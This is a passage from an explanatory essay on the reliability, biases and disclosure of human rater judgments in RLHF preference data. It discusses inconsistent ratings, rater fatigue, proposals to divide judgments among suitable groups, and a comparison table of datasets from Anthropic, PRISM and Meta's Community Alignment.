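In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these, and probably had more than one reasonable way to see the answer in another 14. One participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

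This doesn't mean most ratings are meaningless. The 44 cases were chosen because the scores differed, and about 80% of the nearly identical pairs got similar scores. Scores out of 100 are also less stable than comparisons, which is partly why OpenAI gave up scoring in 2019. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 can still tell that it is better than an insult. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good answer and a bad one, probably reflect real preferences.

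Working conditions could add a bias that more raters would not remove. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state at work can affect which answers get rewarded, and that training can then amplify the effect. Suppose 60% of people prefer a long, careful answer when they are fresh, but only 45% do when they are tired. A million choices by tired raters would give a very precise estimate of 45%. The argument is plausible and easy for a lab to test, but it is not evidence that tired raters have changed a released model.

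The best reply to the objection is that developers used RLHF mainly to make models people could use, not to discover people's deepest values. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT writes the story. A rater doesn't need a theory of value to see which response is better. The InstructGPT team said it was showing how to align a model to a particular group of people for a particular use. Anthropic likewise said its aim was to evaluate its training methods, not to define "helpful" and "harmless".

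This reply works well for following instructions, but less well when the same chatbot answers millions of people's questions about abortion or grief. Both kinds of judgment train the same reward model, so a method that was good enough for the frog story also determines how the chatbot answers moral and political questions.

Coyne suggests separating these judgments by who should make them. A company can decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, but people with the right knowledge should judge whether a medication dose is correct. The company should find out whether the community thinks repeating words from a popular song is offensive. On political controversies, he argues, it should give a representative group of the public a real say. This would need more raters and more training, and somebody would still have to decide how much each judgment counts when they conflict. But a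 vendor would at least know whether a rater's dissent was a mistake or part of what the client had paid for.

### What labs disclose about their raters

Labs have published more about the raters behind some of their research datasets than about those who train their main products. Zhang and colleagues compare Community Alignment with PRISM, which is an academic project, and with the preference data that Anthropic released in 2022:

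| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 people in two countries | 2,215 people in five countries |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | None | 2,582 |

Anthropic's raters made an average of nearly 1,500 comparisons each, so one person's habits could have had a noticeable effect on the data. Raters for Community Alignment averaged about 65. They also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which helps show whether two people disagreed about values or understood the question differently.

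Meta disclosed that it paid these raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. It also said they went through training and attention tests, and that people audited their written explanations. It did not name the company that supplied them, describing it only as a data labelling platform.

Meta's papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3 give much less detail about the people who provided preference data than OpenAI's 2022 account of its InstructGPT raters does. None of these sources covers a chatbot released in 2026.

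To reveal the filter in the example, the lab would need to publish not just the raters' ages and nationalities but also how many people failed the tests or later lost access, who set the gold answers, and how the choices were split before and after the removals. Readers could then see that the share for the blunt answer had risen from 55% to 63%. The lab may not have these figures unless its contract requires the vendor to keep the rejected work.
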